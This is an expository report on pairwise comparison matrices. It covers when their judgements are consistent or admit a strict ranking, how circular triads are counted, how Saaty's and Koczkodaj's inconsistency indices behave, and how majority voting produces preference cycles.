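# Pairwise comparison matrices that admit no strict ranking: sign patterns, cycles and ways to produce a consistent ranking

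## What does a pairwise comparison matrix record, and when is it consistent?

A pairwise comparison matrix is a square table that records, for every two items in a set, which one comes out ahead and by how much. Decision analysts use these tables to weigh criteria and options, and psychologists use them to measure preferences. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into collective ones, use them to represent elections. *Important Facts and Observations about Pairwise Comparisons* (Koczkodaj, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea from the election schemes usually credited to the thirteenth-century philosopher Ramon Llull, through Condorcet's work on voting, to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" of 1927. Pairwise comparison is appealing because most people find it easier to say which of two films they prefer than to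 put twenty films in order.

Pairwise comparisons are usually made to rank all the items from best to worst, but sometimes the judgements do not allow a ranking. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case any order contradicts at least one of those judgements. Many methods produce a ranking anyway, and each discards some of the information in the matrix. How much information there is to lose depends on what the entries mean and how consistent they are with one another.

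### Ratios and their logarithms

Greco, Siraj and Lundy (2021), in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, give a small case. A judge rates A twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C. Asked about A and C directly, the judge answers "four times". With rows and columns in the order A, B, C, the answers fill this matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 4 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 3 \\ 1/4 & 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

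The entry $a_{ij}$, in row $i$ and column $j$, records how many times better the judge finds item $i$ than item $j$. Only three of the nine numbers are separate judgements. The diagonal entries compare each item with itself, and each entry below the diagonal is the reciprocal of the matching entry above it, because if A is twice as good as B then B is half as good as A. A matrix with $a_{ji} = 1/a_{ij}$ for every pair is *reciprocal*. Most authors, including Csató and Bozóki (2026) in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, make this part of the definition of a pairwise comparison matrix. A reciprocal matrix for $n$ items holds $n(n-1)/2$ separate judgements, one per pair.

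Someone who compares A with B, and later B with A, may not give exactly inverse numbers. The standard response is to average out the mismatch, but Magnot (2026), in *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons*, argues that part of it may reflect a systematic shift in the respondent's scale rather than noise. In Magnot's model, however, averaging and the more careful treatment give the same estimated scores and differ only in how much uncertainty they attach to them. Assuming reciprocity therefore makes little difference, at least to the central ranking.

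Ratios multiply along a chain of comparisons, and sums are easier to handle than products. The usual step is therefore to replace each entry by its logarithm, $X_{ij} = \ln a_{ij}$. "Equally good" becomes 0, "twice as good" becomes 0.69 and "half as good" becomes −0.69. The result, the *log matrix*, is skew-symmetric: $X_{ji} = -X_{ij}$, so that swapping the two items flips the sign and leaves the size alone. For the judge above it is

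$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.69 & 1.39 \\ -0.69 & 0 & 1.10 \\ -1.39 & -1.10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Taking logarithms loses no information, because exponentiating the entries restores the ratios. The base of the logarithm is a choice of unit. Tran (2011) notes in *Pairwise Ranking* that changing the base multiplies every entry by the same constant.

In this report, a positive $X_{ij}$ means that the judge prefers $i$, the row item, to $j$, the column item. This convention varies between papers, and sometimes within one. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduces its model with $X_{ij} = s_j - s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$, so a positive entry favours the column item. One section later, it restates the model in terms of matrices and uses $X_{ij} = s_i - s_j$. Using a formula from one convention with a matrix from the other reverses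 the ranking. The mistake is easy to miss because a cycle of preferences is still a cycle when every preference in it is reversed.

### When the sizes add up

If A is twice as good as B and B three times as good as C, then A ought to be six times as good as C. The judge said four. In logarithms, 0.69 + 1.10 makes 1.79, and the matrix has 1.39. A matrix is *consistent* if no such discrepancy occurs anywhere, that is, if

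$$X_{ij} + X_{jk} = X_{ik} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k,$$

or equally $a_{ij}a_{jk} = a_{ik}$. Many writers credit the condition to Thomas Saaty, whose 1977 article made pairwise comparison popular, but Koczkodaj and colleagues find it in at least four studies published between 1939 and 1961.

A matrix comparing two items is always consistent. With three or more items it can be inconsistent, because a full matrix contains more comparisons than it needs. *On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* (2020) attributes inconsistency to this surplus, because $n-1$ comparisons that link all the items are enough to calculate the rest by multiplication. For ten items, that is 9 comparisons out of 45. When human judges make the other 36 comparisons as well, their answers rarely all match the values calculated from the first 9.

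Consistency is worth having because it is the same thing as the existence of scores. Suppose the condition holds. Pick any item $r$ as a reference point and give every item the score $s_i = X_{ir}$, its lead over $r$. Going from $i$ to $j$ by way of $r$,

$$X_{ij} = X_{ir} + X_{rj} = X_{ir} - X_{jr} = s_i - s_j.$$

The middle step uses skew-symmetry, so every entry is a difference of two scores. Conversely, any matrix of score differences is consistent, since $(s_i - s_j) + (s_j - s_k) = s_i - s_k$. The scores are unique up to an additive constant. If a second set $t$ produces the same differences, then $s_i - s_j = t_i - t_j$ for every pair, hence $s_i - t_i = s_j - t_j$, and the two sets differ by the same amount at every item.

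Magnot gives essentially this argument. Ramík and Vlach, in *Measuring Consistency and Inconsistency of Pair Comparison Systems*, prove the ratio version, in which a consistent matrix has positive weights $w_i$ with $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$. Setting $w_i = e^{s_i}$ shows that the two versions are equivalent. If the judge had answered "six times" about A and C, the weights would have been 6, 3 and 1, or any positive multiple of these.

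Jiang and colleagues observe that currency exchange rates form a reciprocal matrix, which is consistent if changing $i$ into $j$ and then $j$ into $k$ always yields the same amount as changing $i$ directly into $k$. Every rate can then be calculated from a single list of prices. Otherwise, a trader can make money by exchanging currencies in a cycle that ends with the original one.

Checking triples is enough only if the matrix has no missing comparisons. The proof uses comparisons between $r$ and every other item, and an incomplete matrix may have no item that was compared with all the others. Jiang and colleagues draw an incomplete example in which every available triangle is consistent, yet six items form a loop whose entries do not cancel.

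### When only the directions agree

To rank items, we only need to know which item wins each comparison, not by how much. The *sign pattern* of $X$ records this with +1 where the row item wins, −1 where it loses and 0 for a tie. Magnot (2026), in *On Strict Ranking by Pairwise Comparisons*, calls this table the characteristic ranking matrix. Without ties, it is equivalent to a tournament in graph theory, which is a diagram with one arrow between every two items, drawn here from the winner to the loser.

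A *strict ranking* orders all the items without ties. It agrees with the matrix if each item has a positive entry against every item below it. A *cycle* is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting item, and a sign pattern without cycles is *acyclic*. A cycle of three items is called a *circular triad*.

The judge's matrix shows how these notions come apart. Keep "A is twice as good as B" and "B is three times as good as C", and vary only the answer about A and C. The three log matrices below correspond to the answers "six times", "four times" and "a quarter as good":

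$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.69 & 1.79 \\ -0.69 & 0 & 1.10 \\ -1.79 & -1.10 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.69 & 1.39 \\ -0.69 & 0 & 1.10 \\ -1.39 & -1.10 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.69 & -1.39 \\ -0.69 & 0 & 1.10 \\ 1.39 & -1.10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With "six times", the matrix is consistent. Scores of 1.79 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C reproduce every entry and give the ranking A, B, C.

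With "four times", no scores reproduce the entries, so the matrix is inconsistent. The ranking A, B, C still agrees with all three judgements, because A beats both others and B beats C. However, the judgements don't settle how far apart the items are. Anyone who wants scores as well as an order must adjust some of the entries, for instance by finding the scores whose differences are closest to the entries in squared error.

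With "a quarter as good", the comparisons form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A ranking that agreed with all three would have to place A above itself. Changing the sizes of the preferences can't fix this while their signs stay the same.

Every consistent matrix is acyclic, because consistency requires the entries around any closed loop to sum to zero, and the entries along a cycle are all positive. The converse is false, since the middle matrix is acyclic but inconsistent. Magnot goes further, writing that strict ranking "appears to be unrelated to consistency" from a purely mathematical viewpoint. That slightly overstates the point, since consistency excludes cycles, but a matrix can be very inconsistent in the sizes of its entries and still determine a clear order.

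The terminology varies between papers. Greco and colleagues use "cardinal consistency" when the sizes add up and "ordinal consistency" when only the directions agree. Tran calls the same two properties strong transitivity and transitivity. Koczkodaj and colleagues use "transitive" as a synonym for "consistent", so they mean the stronger property where Tran means the weaker one.

### Where the numbers come from

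The comparisons often come from one person using a ratio scale. In Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the most widely used method of this kind, a judge arranges a decision into a hierarchy of criteria and options and compares them two at a time. The scale runs from 1 for equal preference to 9 for extreme preference, with reciprocals for the reverse preference. The method derives weights from each matrix and combines them into an overall score for every option. The AHP is a special case of pairwise comparison, and Koczkodaj and colleagues wrote their article partly because researchers kept confusing the two.

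A scale that stops at 9 can produce inconsistency even when the judge makes no mistake. If A is 9 times as good as B and B is 9 times as good as C, a consistent matrix would need an entry of 81 for A against C. Milder cases occur in real answers, such as a matrix reproduced by Csató and Bozóki in which a respondent compared six summer houses. The respondent rated the first house twice as good as the second and the second 7 times as good as the fourth, which implies that the first is 14 times as good as the fourth, but rated it only 7 times as good. The directions of preference in that matrix still fit a single ranking, with house 1 first, followed by 2, 5 and 6 in that order, and then 3 and 4 tied.

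In an election, the *majority margin* of $i$ over $j$ is the number of voters who prefer $i$ to $j$ minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. Margins are skew-symmetric without taking logarithms, and under majority voting they can form cycles even if each voter's own preferences form a ranking.

Contest results need more processing than other comparisons, and this involves choices made before anyone checks the matrix for consistency. Csató and Bozóki describe a study of 25 leading men's tennis players from 1973 to 2013, in which $a_{ij}$ is the number of matches $i$ won against $j$ divided by the number $j$ won against $i$. The entry is missing if two players never met. If one player won every match between them, the ratio would be infinite, so the study substitutes a finite value, in one variant the number of wins plus two. A ratio of 3 to 1 is also less reliable from four matches than from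 thirty-six, so another variant moves the entry towards 1 when two players met only a few times. The treatment of perfect records had little effect on the final ranking, but the correction for the number of matches had a considerable effect.

### A four-item example

Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, use an election among four candidates that is small enough to check by hand and already has most of the complications. Their table of majority margins follows the convention adopted above, a positive entry being a win for the row candidate:

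| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 11 | −7 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **C** | −11 | −5 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 7 | −3 | −9 | 0 |

This matrix can be read as a matrix of logarithms without changing any of its numbers. In base 1.1, the entry 11 means that A is about 2.9 times as good as C. As a natural logarithm, it would mean about 60,000 times as good, which is implausible. The choice of base doesn't affect the signs or whether the entries are additively consistent.

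The margins do not add up in any of the four triples. A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 5, so A should lead C by 6, but it leads by 11. B leads C by 5 and C leads D by 9, so B should lead D by 14, but it leads by 3. These two triples are acyclic, but the other two are circular triads. In one, A beats C by 11, C beats D by 9, and D beats A by 7. In the other, A beats B by 1, B beats D by 3, and D beats A by 7. A longer cycle, A-B-C-D-A, runs through all four candidates, with margins of 1, 5, 9 and 7. No strict ranking of the four agrees with all six margins.

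## Which patterns of preference rule out a strict ranking, and do the usual checks detect them?

The election among A, B, C and D has no strict ranking because its sign pattern contains cycles, as do most patterns on four items. Magnot counts the patterns that match a strict ranking in *On Strict Ranking by Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2025 preprint published in print in 2026. Without ties, each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs can go one of two ways, so there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible patterns. A strict ranking decides every pair, so it matches exactly one pattern. Different rankings match different patterns because they order at least one pair differently. Since $n$ items can be ordered in $n!$ ways, exactly $n!$ patterns match a ranking. For three or more items, this is fewer than the total.

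Three items give eight patterns:

| A against B | B against C | A against C | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | B wins | A wins | A, B, C |
| A wins | C wins | A wins | A, C, B |
| A wins | C wins | C wins | C, A, B |
| B wins | B wins | A wins | B, A, C |
| B wins | B wins | C wins | B, C, A |
| B wins | C wins | C wins | C, B, A |
| A wins | B wins | C wins | none: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
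| B wins | C wins | A wins | none: A beats C, C beats B, B beats A |

Reversing every preference in one of the cyclic patterns produces the other.

The rankable share falls quickly as items are added, because $n!$ grows much more slowly than $2^{n(n-1)/2}$:

| Items | Patterns | Patterns that match a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
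| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

These figures are shares of possible patterns rather than frequencies in real data, and they would be probabilities only for a judge who tossed a fair coin for each pair. A judge with even a rough order in mind will avoid cycles far more often. For ten items, a judge tossing coins would produce a rankable pattern about once in ten million attempts, so a ten-item matrix without cycles is strong evidence that the judge wasn't guessing.

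Consistent matrices are much rarer than matrices that match a strict ranking. *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026) reports that, for four items on Saaty's scale, where each comparison takes one of 17 values (1 to 9 and the reciprocals), only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible matrices are consistent. By comparison, 6,291,456 (26%) match a strict ranking, since there are 24 possible rankings and, under each, all six pairs can take any of eight strengths.

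### Why it is enough to check triples

A cycle can run through any number of items, but if a complete matrix without ties contains any cycle, it also contains a circular triad, a cycle of three items. Checking every triad is therefore enough to tell whether there is a cycle.

To see why, take a cycle of more than three items and compare the first item with the third. If the third beats the first, the first three items form a circular triad. If the first beats the third, skipping the second item leaves a cycle with one item fewer. Repeating this step eventually produces a circular triad, since a cycle can't have fewer than three items.

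In the election, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. A also beats C, so A, C and D form a shorter cycle without B.

Because of this theorem, *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) can define ordinal consistency using only triads. Ten items have 120 triads, which a computer can check instantly, but a person can use a shorter method by hand.

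### Counting wins and circular triads

An item's win count is the number of other items it beats. A strict ranking of $n$ items exists if and only if their win counts are $0, 1, \dots, n-1$ in some order. Iida stated this test in 2009 in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* and left the proof to the reader.

In a strict ranking, the top item beats the other $n-1$, the next beats $n-2$, and so on down to the last, which beats none. Conversely, suppose the win counts are $0, 1, \dots, n-1$. The item with $n-1$ wins beats every other item, so it ranks first. Removing it doesn't change the other counts, because no other item beat it. The remaining $n-1$ items have counts $0, 1, \dots, n-2$, so repeating this step ranks the rest.

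In the election, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A strict ranking would require win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the counts here are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so no strict ranking exists.

The same counts give the number of circular triads. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. In a circular triad, none does. An item with $w_i$ wins beats both members of $\binom{w_i}{2}$ pairs, so adding these up over all items counts every triad that isn't circular, once each. The number of circular triads is what remains:

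$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

For the election this is $4 - (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2$, which agrees with the two found by inspection.

The formula comes from a 1940 paper by Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith on the method of paired comparisons. They also worked out the largest possible value of $d$, which is $(n^3-n)/24$ for odd $n$ and $(n^3-4n)/24$ for even $n$, and used it to define a *coefficient of consistence*:

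$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}.$$

The coefficient $\zeta$ equals 1 if there are no circular triads and 0 if there are as many as possible. Four items allow at most two circular triads, and the election has two, so its $\zeta$ is 0.

That zero is less serious than it sounds, because 24 of the 64 patterns on four items have two circular triads, as many as have none. The two triads in the election also aren't independent, since both include D's win over A. For large sets, deciding each comparison by coin toss would typically give a coefficient near zero. A random triad is circular with probability 1/4, and Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, calculates that the largest possible share of circular triads also approaches 1/4 as $n$ grows.

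Psychologists and food scientists who run tasting panels use the triad count as a significance test of whether a judge can tell the items apart at all. Iida assumes that the judge is competent and adapts the test to the AHP to decide whether the items can be ranked. At the 5% level, the test treats eight items as rankable with up to 7 circular triads, and nine items with up to 13. With five items or fewer, no result can be significant, because random choices produce a cycle-free pattern at least 11.7% of the time.

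A matrix that passes with 13 circular triads is more consistent than random judgements would typically be, but no strict ranking agrees with every judgement in it. Iida treats the triads as deviations from a true order of the items. That may be right for a careful judge, but we can't confirm it from the number of triads.

### Ties and missing comparisons

Ties complicate the question because a ranking could be required to reproduce every judgement, including ties, or it could be allowed to break ties in any way that contradicts no strict preference.

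Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D. The four strict preferences form a cycle, so no ranking, with or without ties, can fit them. But every triad contains a tie, so none is circular. The theorem about triples therefore fails here if only strict preferences count.

Gavalec and Mls (2014), in *Consistency of expert-based preference matrices*, fix this by widening the definition. Their *inconsistent cycle* is a closed chain in which each item is at least as good as the next and at least one preference is strict. They state without proof that a complete matrix with a longer inconsistent cycle always has one of length three, but the earlier argument still works if it starts from an item that strictly beats the next. In the example, A beats B, B beats C, and C ties with A, so the three items form an inconsistent cycle.

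The wider definition determines whether a ranking with ties can reproduce every judgement. Ramík and Vlach give the equivalent condition, *weak transitivity*: if $i$ is at least as good as $j$ and $j$ is at least as good as $k$, then $i$ is at least as good as $k$.

The wider sense of inconsistency is too strict, however, for someone willing to break ties. In a four-item example from Kułakowski, A beats B, C beats D, and the other four comparisons are ties. All four triads are inconsistent in the wider sense. For instance, A beats B although both tie with C. Yet the ranking A, B, C, D contradicts neither strict preference. A judge who can't notice small differences could easily give the three answers about A, B and C if C lies between A and B and is too close to both to distinguish from either.

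With ties, a high count of inconsistent triads doesn't show that a strict ranking has to reverse any preference. The original coefficient also needs a new denominator, because four items can have up to four inconsistent triads with ties but only two without. Kułakowski derives the new maximum for every $n$. As $n$ grows, it approaches 81% of all triads, compared with 25% without ties. In the win-count test, counts of $0, 1, \dots, n-1$ still guarantee a strict ranking, but other counts may come from a tie rather than a cycle.

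A search for circular triads can also miss a cycle when comparisons are missing. Suppose that, in the same cycle of four, nobody compared A with C or B with D. Then no triad has all three of its comparisons, so the search finds nothing even though the cycle is still there. Jiang and colleagues describe such data as "locally acyclic but globally cyclic". This matters for film ratings or sports results, where most pairs may be missing.

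A procedure that handles both ties and gaps builds the ranking from the top. It repeatedly picks an item that no remaining item beats, places it next in the ranking and removes it. If no items are left at the end, the result is a strict ranking that contradicts no strict preference. If the procedure stops early, every remaining item loses to another remaining item. A chain that goes from each item to one that beats it must then eventually revisit an item, and the part between the two visits is a cycle. In the election, the procedure stops before ranking any item, because D beats A, A beats B, B beats C and C beats D.

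### What the consistency ratio measures

Users of the AHP usually rely on a numerical check instead. *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) bases this check on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of ratios. An *eigenvalue* of a matrix $A$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some non-zero vector $w$ satisfies $Aw = \lambda w$, so multiplying $w$ by $A$ only rescales it.

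If $A$ is consistent, its entries are ratios of weights, $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$, and so

$$\sum_j a_{ij}w_j = \sum_j w_i = n\,w_i.$$

The weights are then an eigenvector with eigenvalue $n$. For an inconsistent matrix, the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is greater than $n$, and Saaty's *consistency index* is the excess divided by $n-1$:

$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n-1}.$$

Saaty's proof that the excess can't be negative also reveals what the index responds to. Let $w$ be the eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda_{\max}$, which the AHP uses as its scores, and let $y_{ij} = a_{ij}w_j/w_i$ be the factor by which a judgement exceeds the ratio of the two scores. Dividing each row of $Aw = \lambda_{\max}w$ by $w_i$ and adding up the rows gives

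$$CI = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(y_{ij} + \frac{1}{y_{ij}} - 2\right).$$

Each term is zero if the judgement equals the ratio of the scores and positive otherwise, so the index is half the average misfit per pair. It depends on how far the judgements are from the fitted ratios, and does not single out judgements that point in the opposite direction.

To give the index a scale, Saaty generated 50 matrices of each size, filled them with random values from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals, and averaged their indices. The *consistency ratio* $CR$ is a matrix's index divided by the random average for its size. Saaty suggested that it should be of the order of 0.1, and 0.10 became the standard threshold. *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* notes that Saaty's earlier guideline, which limited the index itself to 0.1, had no theoretical basis. *Classifying Inconsistency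 in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) gives a stricter threshold of 0.05 for three or four items. It also objects to using random matrices as the benchmark, because they don't resemble the judgements of people trying to make sense.

The random averages also vary. Saaty's 1977 average for three items was 0.416, while later tables commonly have 0.58. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) attributes the differences to the simulation method and the number of matrices.

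The main rival is an index that Waldemar Koczkodaj proposed in 1993 for three items and later extended to larger matrices. Brunelli (2018), in *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, gives it as

$$K = \max_{i<j<k}\ \min\left\{\left|1 - \frac{a_{ik}}{a_{ij}a_{jk}}\right|,\ \left|1 - \frac{a_{ij}a_{jk}}{a_{ik}}\right|\right\}.$$

This scores each triad by comparing the direct judgement $a_{ik}$ with the value implied by the other two judgements, and $K$ is the highest score. A triad scores 1/2 if the two values differ by a factor of 2, and 9/10 if they differ by a factor of 10. Unlike the consistency index, $K$ identifies a particular triad for the judge to reconsider.

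### A cycle that passes and a ranking that fails

With three items, everything depends on one number, $\delta = a_{12}a_{23}/a_{13}$, the factor by which the indirect comparison exceeds the direct one. The eigenvector spreads this discrepancy equally over the three pairs, so each misses by a factor of $\delta^{1/3}$ and

$$CI = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta^{1/3} + \delta^{-1/3} - 2\right).$$

Suppose a judge finds A 1.1 times as good as B, B 1.1 times as good as C, and C 1.1 times as good as A. These preferences form a complete cycle. Another judge finds A 9 times as good as B, B 9 times as good as C, and A 9 times as good as C, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

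| | $\delta$ | $CI$ | $CR$ (random average 0.58) | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 1.1s | 1.331 | 0.0045 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Ranking with three 9s | 9 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

The cyclic matrix passes easily, even at the stricter threshold, while the matrix that admits a strict ranking fails by a wide margin. Saaty's own average of 0.416 gives ratios of 0.011 and 0.67, so the choice of table doesn't change either result. Koczkodaj's index puts the two matrices in the same order, which follows from the equivalence Brunelli reports between the two indices for three items.

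The ratio works as intended in both cases. The first judge's answers are all close to "equally good", and scores of 1, 1 and 1 would fit them within 10%. The second judge reached the top of the scale, and the ratio correctly indicates that the sizes of the preferences are inconsistent. It doesn't show whether their directions are consistent.

The election shows the same thing with the directions of preference held fixed. In base 1.1, its margins give a consistency index of 0.21. Dividing by Saaty's random average for four items, 0.851, gives a ratio of about 0.25, which fails the usual threshold. In base 1.05, the index is 0.051 and the ratio is 0.06, which passes. Changing the base alters only the unit of preference, so the pattern has two circular triads in both cases. Koczkodaj's index also falls, from 0.92 to 0.73, but A, C and D remain the worst triad.

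Saaty didn't offer the ratio as a test for cycles. His 1977 article states that reported judgements "need not be transitive" and calls intransitive preferences common. *Tournaments, transitivity and pairwise comparison matrices* (1998) accepts this but recommends making the cycles explicit. It uses tournament theory to count the circular triads and linear programming to list them, so that the judge can review them and change an answer if appropriate.

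### Accepted matrices with cycles

The example with ratios of 1.1 needs a finer scale than whole numbers. On Saaty's usual scale, the weakest strict preference is 2, so the mildest cycle of three items has $\delta = 8$ and a consistency ratio of 0.43. The standard check therefore catches every cycle in a three-item matrix with whole-number answers.

This protection weakens as matrices grow. Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden (2002), in *Problem of inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method*, showed that a matrix can pass the consistency test and still contain contradictory judgements. Iida reproduces an eight-item example from their work in which all but one of the judgements are consistent. The others imply that the second item is a quarter as good as the third, but the judge rates the second item as better than the third. This judgement creates a circular triad among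 the first three items, and five more triads that are inconsistent when ties are counted.

Iida gives the consistency index as 0.073, which makes the ratio about 0.05. (The printed table has the faulty answer as 4, but this index belongs to an answer of 2. An answer of 4 would double the index and push the ratio slightly above 0.10.)

The size of the matrix explains why it passes. Put the same faulty answer, wrong by a factor of 8, into otherwise consistent matrices of different sizes, and divide by Saaty's random averages:

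| Items | $CI$ | $CR$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The cycle is present in every row, but the index averages over all the pairs, and from six items onwards there are enough good answers to mask the bad one. Koczkodaj's index doesn't have this weakness because it uses only the worst triad, so it stays at 0.875 in every row. However, Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues point out in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices* that it has no generally accepted threshold.

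These examples show that accepted matrices can contain cycles, but not how often they do. The experiment by Bozóki and colleagues gives some idea of the consistency ratios of real judgements. In 2010, en experiment with 227 students in Budapest had each student complete two matrices of four, six or eight items, one comparing summer houses by preference and the other comparing countries on an imaginary map by size. The average consistency ratio for the houses rose from 0.09 with four items to 0.13 with eight, crossing the usual threshold. For the countries, the averages were between 0.007 and 0.014.

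Koczkodaj's index is less reassuring about the map task. With eight countries it averaged 0.56, which corresponds to a direct and an indirect comparison that differ by a factor of 2.3. Judgements that look almost perfect on average can therefore include a triad that fits badly. Neither average shows how many of the students' matrices contained a cycle. Finding that out would require counting the wins in each matrix.

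## Where do cycles come from?

Nobody who voted in the election among A, B, C and D needs to have had cyclic preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that majority voting can turn a set of rankings into a cycle. The smallest example has three voters and three options. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Write +1 where a voter prefers the row option and −1 where the voter prefers the column option, with rows and columns in alphabetical order, and add up the three tables:

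$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each table on the left is acyclic. In their sum, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two votes to one.

### Adding sizes and adding signs

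Adding tables together doesn't have to create cycles. Suppose each of $m$ voters gives every option a score, and the log matrix of voter $v$ holds the differences, $X^v_{ij} = s^v_i - s^v_j$. The average entry is then

$$\bar X_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_v (s^v_i - s^v_j) = \bar s_i - \bar s_j.$$

If every voter's matrix is consistent, the average matrix is also consistent, and its scores are the averages of the voters' scores. *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons* (Saari, 2021) proves more generally that any sum of multiples of consistent matrices is consistent.

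Condorcet's three voters could have scored the options as follows: the first gives A 4, B 2 and C 0; the second gives B 2, C 1 and A 0; and the third gives C 2, A 1 and B 0. The averages are 1.67 for A, 1.33 for B and 1 for C, so the ranking is A, B, C. Two of the three voters still prefer C to A, but only by 1 point each, while the first voter prefers A to C by 4.

The cycle appears when signs replace the sizes of the leads. The sign table of a single ranking has no cycle, but it is inconsistent. For the first voter, A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A should lead C by 2, but the table has 1. One measure of the discrepancy is the sum around the loop, $X_{AB} + X_{BC} + X_{CA}$, which would be 0 in a consistent table. It is 1 for each of the three voters, so it is 3 in the total, while everything that distinguishes the options cancels out.

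The same sum works for an electorate of any size. A voter with the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB adds 1 to it, and a voter with any of the other three rankings subtracts 1. In one of Saari's examples, 33 voters split 9 to 24 between these groups, so the margins around the loop must add up to −15. They are −1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and −17 for C over A. The discrepancy is large, but there is no cycle because B beats both A and C. For a cycle, the three options must also be matched closely enough that the discrepancy decides all three contests.

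Jiang and colleagues list four ways of combining ratings from many people into one matrix. Two of them average score differences or the logarithms of score ratios, and cannot produce cycles if everyone rates every item. The other two use only the proportion of people who prefer each item, and can produce cycles even from complete ratings. When ratings are missing, the first two methods can also produce cycles, because different people contribute to different entries. For example, suppose three viewers have each seen only two of three films. If one rates A a star above B, another rates B a star above C, and the third rates C a star above A, the averages form a cycle.

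The problem also affects rankings of AI systems based on people's choices between pairs of answers. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, point out that the usual models rule out cycles by giving each system a single score. They also note that people with different tastes may collectively produce cycles. Their method allows for this by selecting a set of winners instead of producing a full ranking.

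### Every pattern has an electorate

Majorities can produce far more than Condorcet's cycle. In 1953, David McGarvey proved that every sign pattern, on any number of items and with or without ties, is the majority pattern of some group of voters who all have strict rankings. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, give the construction, which uses two voters for each preference in the pattern. To make A beat B when the other items are C, D and E, add voters with these rankings:

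- A, B, C, D, E
- E, D, C, A, B

Both voters prefer A to B but disagree about every other pair, so together they add 2 to A's margin over B and nothing to any other margin. Repeating this for each strict preference builds the whole pattern with at most $n(n-1)$ voters for $n$ items.

Far fewer voters are usually enough. Brandt and colleagues report that later work reduced the number of voters needed to the order of $n/\log n$. Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger found that three voters can produce every tie-free pattern on seven items. Some patterns on eight items need five voters, and five are enough for every pattern on eight or nine. But no fixed number of voters is enough for every number of items.

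Bernard Debord extended the theorem from signs to margins. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) states his result that a skew-symmetric table of whole numbers is the margin table of some electorate if its off-diagonal entries are all even or all odd. This condition is also necessary, because if $k$ of $m$ voters prefer $j$ to $i$, the margin of $i$ over $j$ is $m - 2k$, which is even when $m$ is even and odd when $m$ is odd. For even margins, the construction repeats each of McGarvey's pairs of voters until the margin is large enough. For odd margins, it first subtracts the contribution of one voter with an arbitrary ranking, which leaves even margins.

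For the election among A, B, C and D, whose margins are all odd, this recipe gives 33 voters, but the smallest possible number is 27. A beats C by 11, C beats D by 9 and D beats A by 7. These margins add up to 27, and no voter can add more than 1 to the sum, so at least 27 voters are needed. The following 27 strict rankings reproduce all six margins. Ten voters rank A, C and D in the order A, C, D, eight in the order C, D, A and nine in the order D, A, C. Two of the ten and one of the nine place B directly after A. Of the other 24 voters, any 13 put B first and the remaining 11 put B last.

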